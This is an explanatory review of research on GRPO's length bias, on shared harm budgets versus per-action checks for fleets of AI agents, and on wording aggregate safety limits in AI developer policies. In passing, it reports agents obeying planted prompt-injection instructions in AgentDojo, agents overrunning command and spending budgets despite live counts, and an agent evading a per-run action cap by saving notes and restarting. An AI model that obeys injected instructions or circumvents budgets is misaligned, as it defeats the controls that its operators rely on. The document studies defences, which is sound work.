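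Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, drew attention to this bias. They also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose formula doesn't divide by length, and found the bias in all of them. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because all blocks of text have the same length.

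### Tests of the length effect

Developers had often taken longer answers during training as a sign that a model was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues tested how much of the increase in length might come from dividing by answer length. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on competition mathematics with GRPO and with their own version, Dr. GRPO, which divides by a constant instead.

Answers grew longer under both methods as the model's scores improved. Under GRPO they kept growing even when the improvement slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Wrong answers to test questions were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues saw a similar difference in answer length with a Llama model.

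The experiments don't isolate the effect of length, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by the standard deviation of each question's scores, which changes how much weight each question gets. If only one of 16 answers is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, about half its value when eight are correct. GRPO therefore magnifies differences in score about twice as much on the harder question.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, wrong answers first got shorter, then much longer. When a model trained only on its correct answers, its wrong answers stayed about as long as its correct ones.

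This suggests that the growth comes from the way GRPO trains on wrong answers, but Samineni and colleagues didn't compare different divisors. Correct answers also became slightly longer under GRPO, although dividing by length should favour short ones, so something else must also have affected length.

Training only on correct answers would remove the bias against short wrong ones, but it can also lower accuracy. In the Countdown experiment, the model trained this way solved 54% of the puzzles, compared with 71% for GRPO. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, trained a larger model only on correct answers, and its score on a mathematics competition fell from 55% to 49%. Training the same model only on wrong answers left that score almost unchanged and improved its results on other tests. Mu and colleagues report that their findings hold despite GRPO's length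 bias.

The bias should be larger when answers to the same question vary more in length. If all the answers have 1,000 tokens, dividing by length is the same as dividing by a constant. If two wrong answers have 900 and 1,100 tokens, their weights per token differ by 22%, compared with a factor of ten in the table.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) reports results that fit this explanation. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose answers varied greatly in length, GRPO was unstable and left wrong answers much longer than correct ones. Training was stable on another model, which had already learned long reasoning from a stronger one and whose answers to a given question varied less than half as much in length. Two models are too few to confirm the explanation, especially since they differ in other ways, but the bias may well be minor when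 answers have similar lengths.

### What a constant divisor leaves open

With a constant divisor, all tokens in equally wrong answers carry the same penalty, as in the last column of the table. Liu and colleagues suggest setting the divisor to the maximum number of tokens the model may write.

Another method, DAPO, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which is 2,200 in the example. Every token in the group has the same divisor, which removes the dilution between answers to the same question. Dilution between questions remains, because a question whose answers are ten times as long has a divisor ten times as large.

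Changing the divisor doesn't change the score, so it can't remove the incentive to add filler. Chen and colleagues used Dr. GRPO's formula, which drops GRPO's division by length, in their factuality experiments, so that division can't have caused the irrelevant claims there.

A better divisor doesn't limit length either. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with DAPO's divisor, its answers to one mathematics test averaged more than 12,000 tokens, and 19.5% were correct. They then added a penalty proportional to each answer's length in tokens. The best version averaged about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right.

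Nohara and colleagues tried to shorten a model's answers by having it write 16 answers and training it on only the eight shortest, but the answers became longer than with no length control. They suspect this happened because the method excluded long wrong answers from training, so those answers went unpenalized.

The right penalty also depends on the task. On the hardest of the four mathematics tests, the two Qwen3 models kept getting more accurate as their answers grew longer, so a penalty strong enough to shorten those answers would have reduced accuracy.

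## Checks on single actions and shared budgets in fleets of AI agents

A developer can use rewards to change how one model tends to behave, but a company that runs hundreds of AI agents also has to limit what they do together. Most controls on agents apply to one action at a time, such as checking that a payment is below a cap or that the agent has permission to delete a file. These per-unit limits, like the US limit on sulfur dioxide from each new boiler, do not cap the total.

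The company could instead set one shared budget for the whole fleet's possible harm, subtract the harm each action may do, and refuse any action that would exceed what remains. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) compared the two approaches in a simulation.

### Fifty agents and one price alert

In the simulation, a company has 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per order, and another rule limits how often it can buy. The company will tolerate up to $250,000 of losses in a trading day. A loss here is the part of an order's value that the company couldn't recover by cancelling the order, claiming a refund or otherwise undoing the purchase.

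Normally, the agents buy at different times and losses stay within the tolerance. When a supplier's price jumps, every agent receives the same alert. Buying immediately makes sense for each of them, so many buy at once. If all 50 placed one order at the cap, the fleet would commit $2.5 million without breaking a rule.

The simulation runs for 1,000 time steps. Each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step, except in the 50 steps after the alert, when the chance is 5%. Before the limit on buying frequency is applied, this gives about 24 orders in the calm steps and 125 in the burst. The median order is about $15,000, and the company recovers an average of 75% of an order's value.

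### Charging for the loss that remains

A budget could simply count orders or add up their face value. But a draft order that the company can cancel puts much less money at risk than a signed long-term contract. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore charge each order for the loss likely to remain after recovery. They use the 95th percentile of that loss, an amount that the actual loss exceeds only 5% of the time:

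charge = 0.52 × order value

The average loss is 25% of the order's value, so a $20,000 order costs the company an average of $5,000 but uses up $10,400 of the budget. A budget equal to the company's tolerance of $250,000 covers 24 such orders.

Before an agent's order reaches the supplier, separate software identifies the type of action and calculates the charge, so the agent can't set the charge itself. The agent, its workflow and the company each have an account with its own budget, and the software blocks the order if the charge would take any of the three over budget.

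Otherwise, it reserves the charge in all three accounts in a single step, so two agents can't spend the same remaining money. The charge becomes permanent if the order goes through and returns to the accounts if the agent cancels it. With $8,000 left, for example, the software would refuse a $20,000 order but accept a $15,000 order, whose charge is $7,800. Tuna vessels with fixed dolphin limits also had running budgets, but their crews didn't know how many dolphins a set would kill until the dolphins had died.

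### What happens as the fleet grows

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler ran the simulation 300 times with each kind of control. The 50 agents exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs with per-order checks, even though every purchase followed the rules. They never exceeded it under the shared budget.

The table shows average losses as the fleet grows and the company's tolerance stays at $250,000.

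| Agents | Per-order checks: losses ÷ tolerance | Per-order checks: total losses | Per-order checks: losses per agent | Shared budget: losses ÷ tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Below 1 | Below $250,000 | Below $25,000 | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | $600,000 | $12,000 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | $2.4 million | $12,000 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | $12 million | $12,000 | About 0.48 |

As the fleet grows from 50 to 1,000 agents, losses per agent stay at about $12,000 while total losses grow twentyfold. A manager who monitored only the average loss per agent would see no change. The per-order checks allow this growth but create no incentive for it, because adding agents does not loosen the cap on any order.

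The figure is 0.48 because the charges are cautious. When the account is full, the charges add up to the tolerance, but the average loss is only 25/52 of the charge, or about 48%.

The fixed budget becomes very restrictive in a large fleet. It allows about a fifth of the losses that 50 agents cause under per-order checks, and about a hundredth of those that 1,000 agents cause. If losses are roughly proportional to purchases, the last 950 agents add almost nothing to what the company can buy. The company could raise the budget as it added agents, but a budget proportional to fleet size would be a ratio limit again.

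### Why a breaker comes too late

A simpler option is a circuit breaker, which lets the agents buy freely until observed losses reach $250,000, then halts them all. Even with instant loss reports, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance, because the breaker could act only after an order had gone through. When the reports arrived 50 steps late, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as much as with no breaker.

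The delay matters so much because the burst lasts only 50 steps. During the burst, the agents place about 2.5 orders per step and each order loses roughly $4,000 on average, so the fleet loses about $10,000 per step. A 50-step delay can therefore add $500,000 in losses. In a real company, the delay could be longer, since it may take weeks to find out whether a supplier will accept a return. Breakers are better suited to harm that builds slowly and can be detected immediately.

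### When the charges are wrong

The shared budget limits total charges, so it limits losses only if the charges are about right. An event that makes agents buy together may also make their purchases harder to undo. For example, a supplier may refuse returns if many customers try to return the same goods.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this by cutting average recovery during the burst from 75% to 25%. An average burst order then lost 75% of its value, but the account still charged 52%. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, even though the account showed the company within its budget.

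Each dollar charged now represented an average loss of 48 cents for an ordinary order and $1.44 for a burst order. When the account is full, average losses exceed the tolerance if burst orders make up more than about 54% of the charges.

The software could raise its charges when it detects a burst, but it has very little time, because a burst of 2.5 orders of $15,000 per step would use up an untouched budget in about 13 steps. With a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than no detection.

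Charges can also be too low from the start. When the account charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Doubling the budget had nearly the same effect, with up to 33% of runs over the tolerance. In both cases, losses average about 0.96 times the tolerance when the account is full, so losses only slightly above average exceed it.

Overcharging is safer than undercharging, but it blocks more spending. At four times the correct charge, the account let through only 5% of the value that agents proposed to spend. A company will quickly notice that its agents can buy very little, but it may not notice undercharging until losses occur.

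Renewing the budget also creates a gap. In a test with three windows, a campaign that spread its harmful actions over time got 72% of them through because the budget reset in each window, just as a per-episode cost limit resets in each training episode.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that a single account for all three windows, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either stopped the fleet's work or made no difference. Ordinary orders typically use about 85% of the budget in each window, so they alone would exhaust the longer account before the end of the second window.

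Agents that deliberately try to evade a shared budget can cause further losses, so the company also has to protect the accounting from manipulation.

### The cost in refused work

When the budget equaled the tolerance, all ordinary orders before the burst went through, but only 14% of burst orders did. Many of the refused orders may have been good purchases, since the price was rising. After the burst used up the budget, the account also refused ordinary orders until the next window. An urgent order late in the day could fail because less important orders had used up the budget that morning.

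A smaller budget blocked surprisingly few ordinary orders. At half the tolerance, 93% still went through, so the budget mainly restricts bursts. This helps the company if a burst is a mistake, but seriously hurts it if the burst is a real opportunity.

People can let more ordinary orders through after a burst by approving exceptions. In one test, an approver could allow up to 50 extra actions per window, which raised the share of ordinary orders accepted after the burst to 93%. This added $75,000 of approved losses, which the software recorded separately. A full account loses about $120,000 on average, so the combined losses would usually still be below $250,000. The approver's limit matters because unlimited exceptions would remove the cap.

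Separate budgets for each workflow also help. When one workflow used up most of the shared account, another could complete only 48% of its work. Limiting the first workflow to 60% of the total budget raised the second's completion rate to 89%.

Charging by likely loss is also less restrictive than capping the face value of orders. In a fleet with both refundable and final transactions, it allowed 1.8 times as much spending at the same level of safety. That ratio fell to 1.2 as the transactions became more alike, so a company whose orders are similar may prefer the simpler cap.

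### Agents that take the same action

All of this assumes that a shared event makes many agents act together. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for evidence in 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In τ-bench, agents handle customer-service requests. AgentDojo tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read.

Payments, refunds, deletions and other external actions made up 22% of the agents' tool calls. Across repeated runs of 165 τ-bench tasks, the task largely determined which external action an agent took. In AgentDojo, a single planted instruction led agents working on different tasks to take the same external action in 84% of runs on average, and never in less than 48%.

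The τ-bench result is unsurprising because agents that receive the same refund request will often issue the same refund. The AgentDojo result is more informative because the agents' tasks differed. Both support the idea that agents facing the same context tend to take the same action, but neither shows how often agents in a real fleet face the same context. Benchmark runs cannot establish Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's claim that correlated action is "the common case".

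Using several different models may not help much. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, asked seven language models how they would trade in 64 market scenarios. After removing the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, they found that the rest was still correlated across models, more strongly among the more capable ones. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. The trend with capability rests on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so it is less certain than the reported significance suggests.

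Ross and colleagues use a standard formula to show why adding more agents does not average out such behaviour:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one agent's behaviour, ρ is the average correlation between agents and N is their number. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second does not. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of agents would remove only about half the variance.

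Acting together can also be useful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to an asset's true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every model received the same misleading commentary, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. A shared budget would limit how much the agents could stake on such commentary, though it would not correct it.

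*Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) reports a pilot of a game in which players choose between two sides and the smaller side wins. The more capable agents followed the same rule and moved together, as if none expected the others to reason the same way. A large enough group that moves together always loses. The pilot had only 11 players and one pair of models, so it is weak evidence about fleets in general.

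### Telling agents about the budget

Language-model agents can exceed a shared budget even when they can see how much of it they have used. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested teams of three agents that were allowed 20 commands between them. The teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, typically using about three times their allowance. When the agents could see a live count of commands, they still exceeded the limit in four of five runs.

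When the software that executed the commands blocked the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five runs per condition is a small sample, but the results suggest that the account needs to be able to block actions. According to Heng, dividing a shared allowance into fixed quotas can also work. This experiment limited the number of commands rather than the harm they caused, so the software did not have to estimate how much to deduct for each one.

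Some proposed systems for delegating work between agents do not do this accounting themselves. *AIP* (2026) describes a protocol in which one agent can authorise another to spend up to a set amount, such as 50 cents. The protocol's check does not track cumulative spending and leaves that to the software that runs the agents. If an agent gave 100 others this permission, they could spend $50 in total without any of them exceeding its limit.

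*AESP* (2026) avoids this by also deducting each sub-agent's spending from its parent's budget, so an agent and all its descendants share one limit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) extends the idea beyond money by capping irreversible actions and the cumulative extent of possible damage in a session. These caps can only fall as one agent delegates to another.

### Other accounts for agent actions

Three other designs from 2026 keep a running account of an agent's actions, but their tests cover single tasks or runs, not fleets. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) borrows the idea of reserves from insurance. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) counts an agent's activity during a task. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents TAS, a system that gives each step a risk score.

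| Design | What it charges | What one account covers | Where it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and Bindschaedler | Loss likely to remain after recovery | A company's whole fleet, for one window | Simulated purchasing |
| Chen | Cautious estimate of possible loss | One run or scenario | Databases, simulated refunds and recorded customer-service runs |
| Du and colleagues | Tool calls, calls that change something, and tokens, plus any totals the user states | One task | Four security benchmarks |
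| Pan and colleagues | Risk score for each step | One workflow | Three safety benchmarks |

In Chen's reserve budget system, each risky action requires a reserve for the possible loss, which the system does not return even if nothing goes wrong. If the budget can't cover the reserve, the system substitutes a safer action, such as recording a proposed deletion for review. Chen tested three language models on two database clean-up tasks in which a careless deletion would cause a loss. With a budget of 500, the system prevented the loss in all 30 runs.

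That result is little evidence of how well the budget was set. Deleting the table in one task required a reserve of about 6,359, which an account with 500 could never cover. With a budget of 6,500, two models deleted the table in all five of their runs and the third did so in two. The account only checked whether the budget covered the reserve, so it could not determine whether the deletion was a mistake.

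A simulation of customer-service refunds shows a more gradual trade-off. Without a limit, the average loss was $302. A budget of 400 reduced it to $52 while allowing 63% of the agent's actions, weighted by importance. A budget of 1,000 allowed every action and prevented no loss. Since each scenario had its own account, running more scenarios would increase the total reserve.

Du and colleagues designed RATION mainly to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. If the user asks for at most three emails, the system blocks the fourth. It also uses earlier runs of similar tasks to learn thresholds for the number of tool calls, calls that change something, and tokens. When an agent would exceed a threshold, the system pauses the action, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. After five pauses, the threshold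 is 7.6 times its original level, so it acts as a series of checkpoints rather than a cap.

On the hardest benchmark, RATION reduced the share of successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%, and agents completed slightly more of their tasks under attack. On the other three, it reduced the share from 47–63% to at most 1.4%.

Du and colleagues also added the controls one at a time, which helps separate the effects of running totals and single-action checks. On the AgentDyn benchmark, 22.4% of attacks succeeded with single-action checks based on the user's request. Adding the user's stated totals cut this to 9.1%. Once the system also restricted the agent's tools, the learned thresholds cut the rate from 5.9% to 1.4%, but task completion under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%.

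In the telecom part of the hardest benchmark, the stated totals reduced successful attacks only from 17.2% to 14.7%, and the learned thresholds made no further difference. Running totals can add protection to checks on single actions, but how much depends on the task.

In TAS, Pan and colleagues give each workflow a budget of 20 risk points. The rule-based part of the score assigns as little as 0.4 points to a low-risk read and at least 26.4, more than the whole budget, to a critical, irreversible action. Before each step, TAS samples 200 possible outputs and estimates the risk from roughly the worst 5% of them, which makes it sensitive to rare disasters that a limit on average risk could miss. If the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, TAS rejects the step and tries another.

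Across four language models, TAS reduced the average success rate of attacks in the user's prompt from 76.9% to 45.2%, and the rate for attacks hidden in outside material from 48.6% to 29.7%. It needed 2.34 times as much computation as an agent with no defence.

When Pan and colleagues removed parts of TAS one at a time, removing the shared budget weakened it most. With GPT-5.2, for example, the success rate of attacks in the user's prompt rose from 48.4% to 81.3%. But for all four models, attacks then succeeded at least as often as with no defence, which suggests that removing the budget also removed the system's ability to refuse steps. To measure the benefit of sharing one budget, they would have had to replace it with a separate limit for each step.

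### From simulations to working fleets

None of these studies reports results from a fleet in commercial use. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated both the purchases and the losses, and describe their work as a feasibility study. Their simulation left out refunds to the account, which would have reduced the amount of refused work. They built and timed the accounting software, which took 2.6 microseconds to reserve and confirm a charge, but it ran in memory on a single machine with no backup.

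Chen ran tests with real language models and a real database, but left a trial on a commercial platform to future work. Du and colleagues tested RATION only in simulated or isolated environments and call it a proof of concept. TAS has results only from benchmarks.

A working fleet would also have to cope with ordinary computer faults. Suppose an agent sends a $20,000 order, the supplier accepts it, and the reply gets lost. If the account releases the reserved money and the agent tries again, the company may buy the goods twice while the account deducts the price only once. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes reserving the maximum charge before sending a request and giving the request an identifier, so that a repeat does not count as a new one. This method kept spending within the budget in every sequence of crashes, repeats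 and lost connections that Zhu and Wang evaluated.

Companies already use simpler shared limits, each of which caps one known quantity. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler cite credit-card limits, cloud-computing quotas and risk checks on financial trades. Even such simple limits can be hard to enforce on agents. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which language-model agents overran a budget, even though spending on a model is much easier to measure than the harm from a leaked medical record. For harms with no common unit, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest separate budgets for money, lost data and downtime.

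## How to word a safety limit for AI agents

Someone has to write down what a budget covers before software can count an agent's actions against it. Most limits published by AI researchers and developers apply to a share of outputs, one model or one run. The few that come close to capping a total don't include a number.

### How people word limits on AI now

*Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines safety as meeting each constraint with a probability that the user chooses. Its example is a ratio limit that allows a language model to produce harmful outputs in less than 1% of cases. A model that gives a million answers a day could give almost 10,000 harmful ones and still comply.

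In one test, the method caused 3 collisions in 10 million actions, compared with 1,000 to 3,000 for a Lagrangian method that performed equally well. That is a large improvement, but it is still a rate, so it doesn't limit how many collisions a larger fleet could have.

Risk thresholds usually limit risk per unit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points. The rule applies to each system separately, but if 100 systems each raise the chance by 0.01 points, together they raise it by about one point. The paper also cites US aviation guidance, which allows a one in a billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing.

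Most AI developers instead set thresholds for what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found these thresholds in nine companies' policies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) requires each model's remaining risk to be within "acceptable levels". It doesn't define those levels or limit the combined risk from all the models.

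Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that individual users and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Read literally, this limit applies to each user separately. If a model raised each user's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe by an average of one in a billion, the increase per user would be insignificant, but a billion users would cause one extra catastrophe a year on average. Anthropic also aims to avoid lasting changes to its safety practices that "significantly increase the level of risk". Ten changes could each meet this limit and still add up to a significant increase.

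Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent takes in a row. Osogami argues that even if each action is harmless, nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimized actions is harmless. In the simplest version, regulators allow sequences of T actions once they know that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions have very low risk. This limits the length of each run but not the number of runs, so 1,000 agents limited to 100 actions each could take 100,000 actions in total.

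In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a total limit on the expected harm from a deployed AI system. They divide this budget among the system's data, hardware and models. Each system has its own budget, so a company with ten systems would have ten budgets.

Developers can also set a quota for safety work. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Because that total was fixed, the pledged amount became a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. That figure is a cost rather than a pledge, and it doesn't show how much harm the monitoring prevents.

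### Which harm counts

A developer that limits its agents to 10 serious incidents a year would first have to define a serious incident. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that a model will contribute to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in damage or losses from a single incident. That threshold makes sense for a framework about catastrophes, but it would be too high for an annual limit, because a hundred incidents that killed 40 people each would not count toward the 10.

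Counting deaths, dollars and leaked records instead of incidents avoids this problem and stops a developer from reporting several failures as one incident. Banerjee and Raju combine different harms into a single number that reflects severity, how many people are affected and how quickly the effects could spread. This is convenient, but it allows a developer with few financial losses to leak more medical records without exceeding the limit. Similarly, Alaska's single allowance for all skates let vessels fill it with the most vulnerable species. Separate totals for each harm are safer when people would not accept more of one harm in exchange for less of another.

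The limit also has to cover harm that an agent only helps to cause. If an agent drafts a fraudulent payment and an employee approves it, the loss might not count under a rule about harm "caused by agents". A developer could then meet the limit by adding an approval step. OpenAI's framework refers to harm to which a model will "materially contribute", which is better wording for a limit.

### Whose total it is

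A limit of 10 incidents per agent allows 10,000 incidents from 1,000 agents. A limit of 10 per customer allows 2,000 incidents from a developer with 200 customers. A limit of 10 on the developer's total allows at most 10, although 20 developers could still have 200 between them.

It usually makes sense to apply the limit to the developer first. All its customers may be running the same model, so one flaw can affect them all, and only the developer is likely to see the pattern. The developer can divide its total allowance among customers, as the 1992 tuna agreement divided allowed dolphin deaths among vessels, so that one careless customer doesn't use it all up.

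Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved away from a limit on its own total risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", whatever other developers did. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

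Anthropic is right that society bears the industry's total risk, but nobody currently enforces a limit on that total. Until someone does, each developer can argue that its own contribution is small. Suppose ten developers each pose an independent 1% chance of a catastrophe per year. The combined chance is about 9.6%, and it would still be about 8.6% if one developer stopped, so each could say that stopping would make little difference.

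Anthropic's policy has some protection against this. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk. These rules make the argument harder to use without notice, but they don't cap the total risk.

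OpenAI and Anthropic now both favour shared limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to agree on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, and to raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards work. The proposal does not specify that limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, calls for legislation that includes "speed limits" on AI systems improving themselves. A speed limit restricts exposure directly by restricting how much progress happens in a given period. It could be easier to enforce than a limit on harm that nobody can measure in advance.

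### When the count starts again

If a limit applies to each model separately, a developer that releases five models a year gets five allowances, even if each model replaces the last. A yearly limit of 10 incidents across all models avoids this, but if it resets on 1 January, agents could cause 10 incidents on 31 December and 10 more the next day without exceeding it.

A rolling window would prevent that by always counting the previous 365 days. But one terrible week could then stop the agents for most of a year. A second limit, such as three incidents in any 30 days, makes it less likely that one bad week uses up the whole year's allowance. The 30-day limit would not be enough by itself, because it would allow about 36 incidents a year.

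Limits on autonomous operation can fail if they reset with each new run. Osogami objects to limits on the computing power used in a single run because an agent can store its results and use them in another run. The same objection applies to Osogami's own proposal. An agent limited to 100 actions could save its notes after the 99th, stop, and continue in a new run. The limit should therefore count all actions on a task across runs, and the count should reset only after a person has reviewed the work.

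For harms that can't be undone, such as leaked medical records, a hospital might reasonably set a single limit that covers the whole time it uses an agent.

### Who sets the denominator

An agent can meet a per-step limit by adding idle steps, so the denominator of a ratio should be something the developer doesn't control. For an agent that settles insurance claims, counting claims is better than counting steps, because customers decide how many claims to submit.

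Another option is to divide by a past figure that nobody can change, as economists proposed for California's fuel standard. Anthropic's policy does something similar with its threshold for AI research that is sped up by AI. One way to reach the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of automated research. The baseline reflects progress without significant help from AI, including the fastest pace Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models.

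Suppose that in a normal year, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). If Anthropic had compared each year's pace with that of the year before, the pace could have grown 1.8-fold every year. After four years, progress would be more than ten times as fast, but the threshold would still not have been met because the pace had not doubled in any one year.

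Part of the baseline is still Anthropic's own estimate of how fast it would have progressed without AI. The numerator can be an estimate too. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Acting on a forecast is sensible for an early warning, since waiting for proof could mean acting too late, but outsiders will find a forecast harder to check than an observation.

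### Before or after the harm

A limit of 10 incidents could mean that the agents stop after the tenth, or that no agent may start an action whose risk exceeds the remaining budget. The first version works like the circuit breaker in the purchasing simulation, which acted too late. Even after someone learns of the tenth incident, stopping the agents takes time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a system that can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If 10,000 agents each take an action every five seconds, they take 70,000 more actions in 35 seconds.

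Under the second version, software reserves part of the budget before each action. If each task has a 2 in a million chance of a serious incident, each one uses 0.000002 incidents of the budget, and a budget of 10 incidents covers 5 million tasks. A developer that halves the risk can do 10 million tasks with the same budget, which is a good incentive to make tasks safer.

A developer can also get 10 million tasks by halving its estimate of the risk without reducing the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates, and the simulation of purchasing agents showed that losses can exceed a budget when the charges are too low. An outside auditor should therefore set the charges and compare them with actual incidents. If the charges add up to 4 by June but 8 incidents have occurred, the auditor should probably double the charges, because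 there would be only about a 5% chance of 8 or more incidents if the charges were right.

### Who may raise the limit

A safety limit doesn't commit a developer to anything if the developer can raise it whenever it becomes inconvenient. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the last of these as current in December.

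At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. AiNews reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under this provision, OpenAI could loosen its limit because a competitor was careless.

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

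Developers need some freedom to change their limits because the early ones are partly guesswork. One solution is to let developers tighten a limit immediately but require outside consent and public notice to loosen it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable.

With these choices made, the limit might read:

> The developer's agents, including those its customers run, may materially contribute to at most 10 serious incidents in any 365 days and at most three in any 30. Before each action, control software must reserve the action's estimated risk from the remaining risk budget, and block the action if the budget is too small. An outside auditor defines "serious incident", sets the risk estimates and counts the incidents. Only the regulator may raise the limit, after 90 days' public notice.

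### Turning a total into a rate

Engineers can't easily design for a limit of "10 incidents a year", because how safe each task must be depends on how many tasks the agents do. They find the rate they need by dividing the limit by the expected number of tasks a year. At 5 million tasks, 10 incidents is 2 per million tasks. If the workload grows to 50 million, the rate has to fall to 0.2 per million.

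| Tasks per year | Highest rate that keeps the total to 10 | Incidents if the rate stays at 2 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 per million | 2 |
| 5 million | 2 per million | 10 |
| 50 million | 0.2 per million | 100 |
| 500 million | 0.02 per million | 1,000 |

The developer should aim for an average below 10 incidents a year. If incidents are independent and average 10 a year, the total will exceed 10 by chance in about 42% of years. Keeping that chance below 5% requires an average of about six incidents a year, or 1.2 per million tasks at 5 million tasks a year.

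The lower the required incident rate, the more test tasks a developer needs to verify it. If agents complete a million test tasks without an incident, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 per million. Showing that it is below 0.2 per million would take about 15 million tasks without an incident. The developer should therefore increase the number of tasks gradually instead of going from 5 million to 50 million at once.

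### Keeping a ratio beside the total

The incident rate is worth tracking even when a developer is well within its yearly total, because the developer can use it to spot a problem before the service grows. Suppose a new service has 5 incidents in its first million tasks. That is only half the yearly allowance, but at the same rate the service would have 25 incidents by 5 million tasks.

A falling incident total can also hide declining quality. If customers leave and the number of tasks drops from 5 million to 2.5 million, incidents might fall from 10 to 8 while the rate rises from 2 to 3.2 per million tasks, which leaves each remaining customer worse off.

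A regulator could limit both the rate of incidents and the total number. If the limits were 2 incidents per million tasks and 10 incidents in total, a developer with 3 million tasks would be allowed 6 incidents. Adding a million trivial tasks would raise this to 8, so a small developer could still benefit from adding them, but its allowance could never exceed 10. Calculating the rate separately for each type of task would make adding trivial tasks less useful.

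Serious incidents may be too rare for the rate to give much warning. At 2 incidents per million tasks and 5 million tasks a year, a developer should expect less than one incident a month, and a month with three could be bad luck. Blocked actions are more informative if there are many of them. If the software blocks 200 dangerous actions for every incident that gets through, a normal month has about 167, and a rise to 250 would be hard to explain by chance. It might mean that the agents have become more dangerous or that the software has become better at catching them, so someone would have to find out which.

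### When a total blocks a safer system

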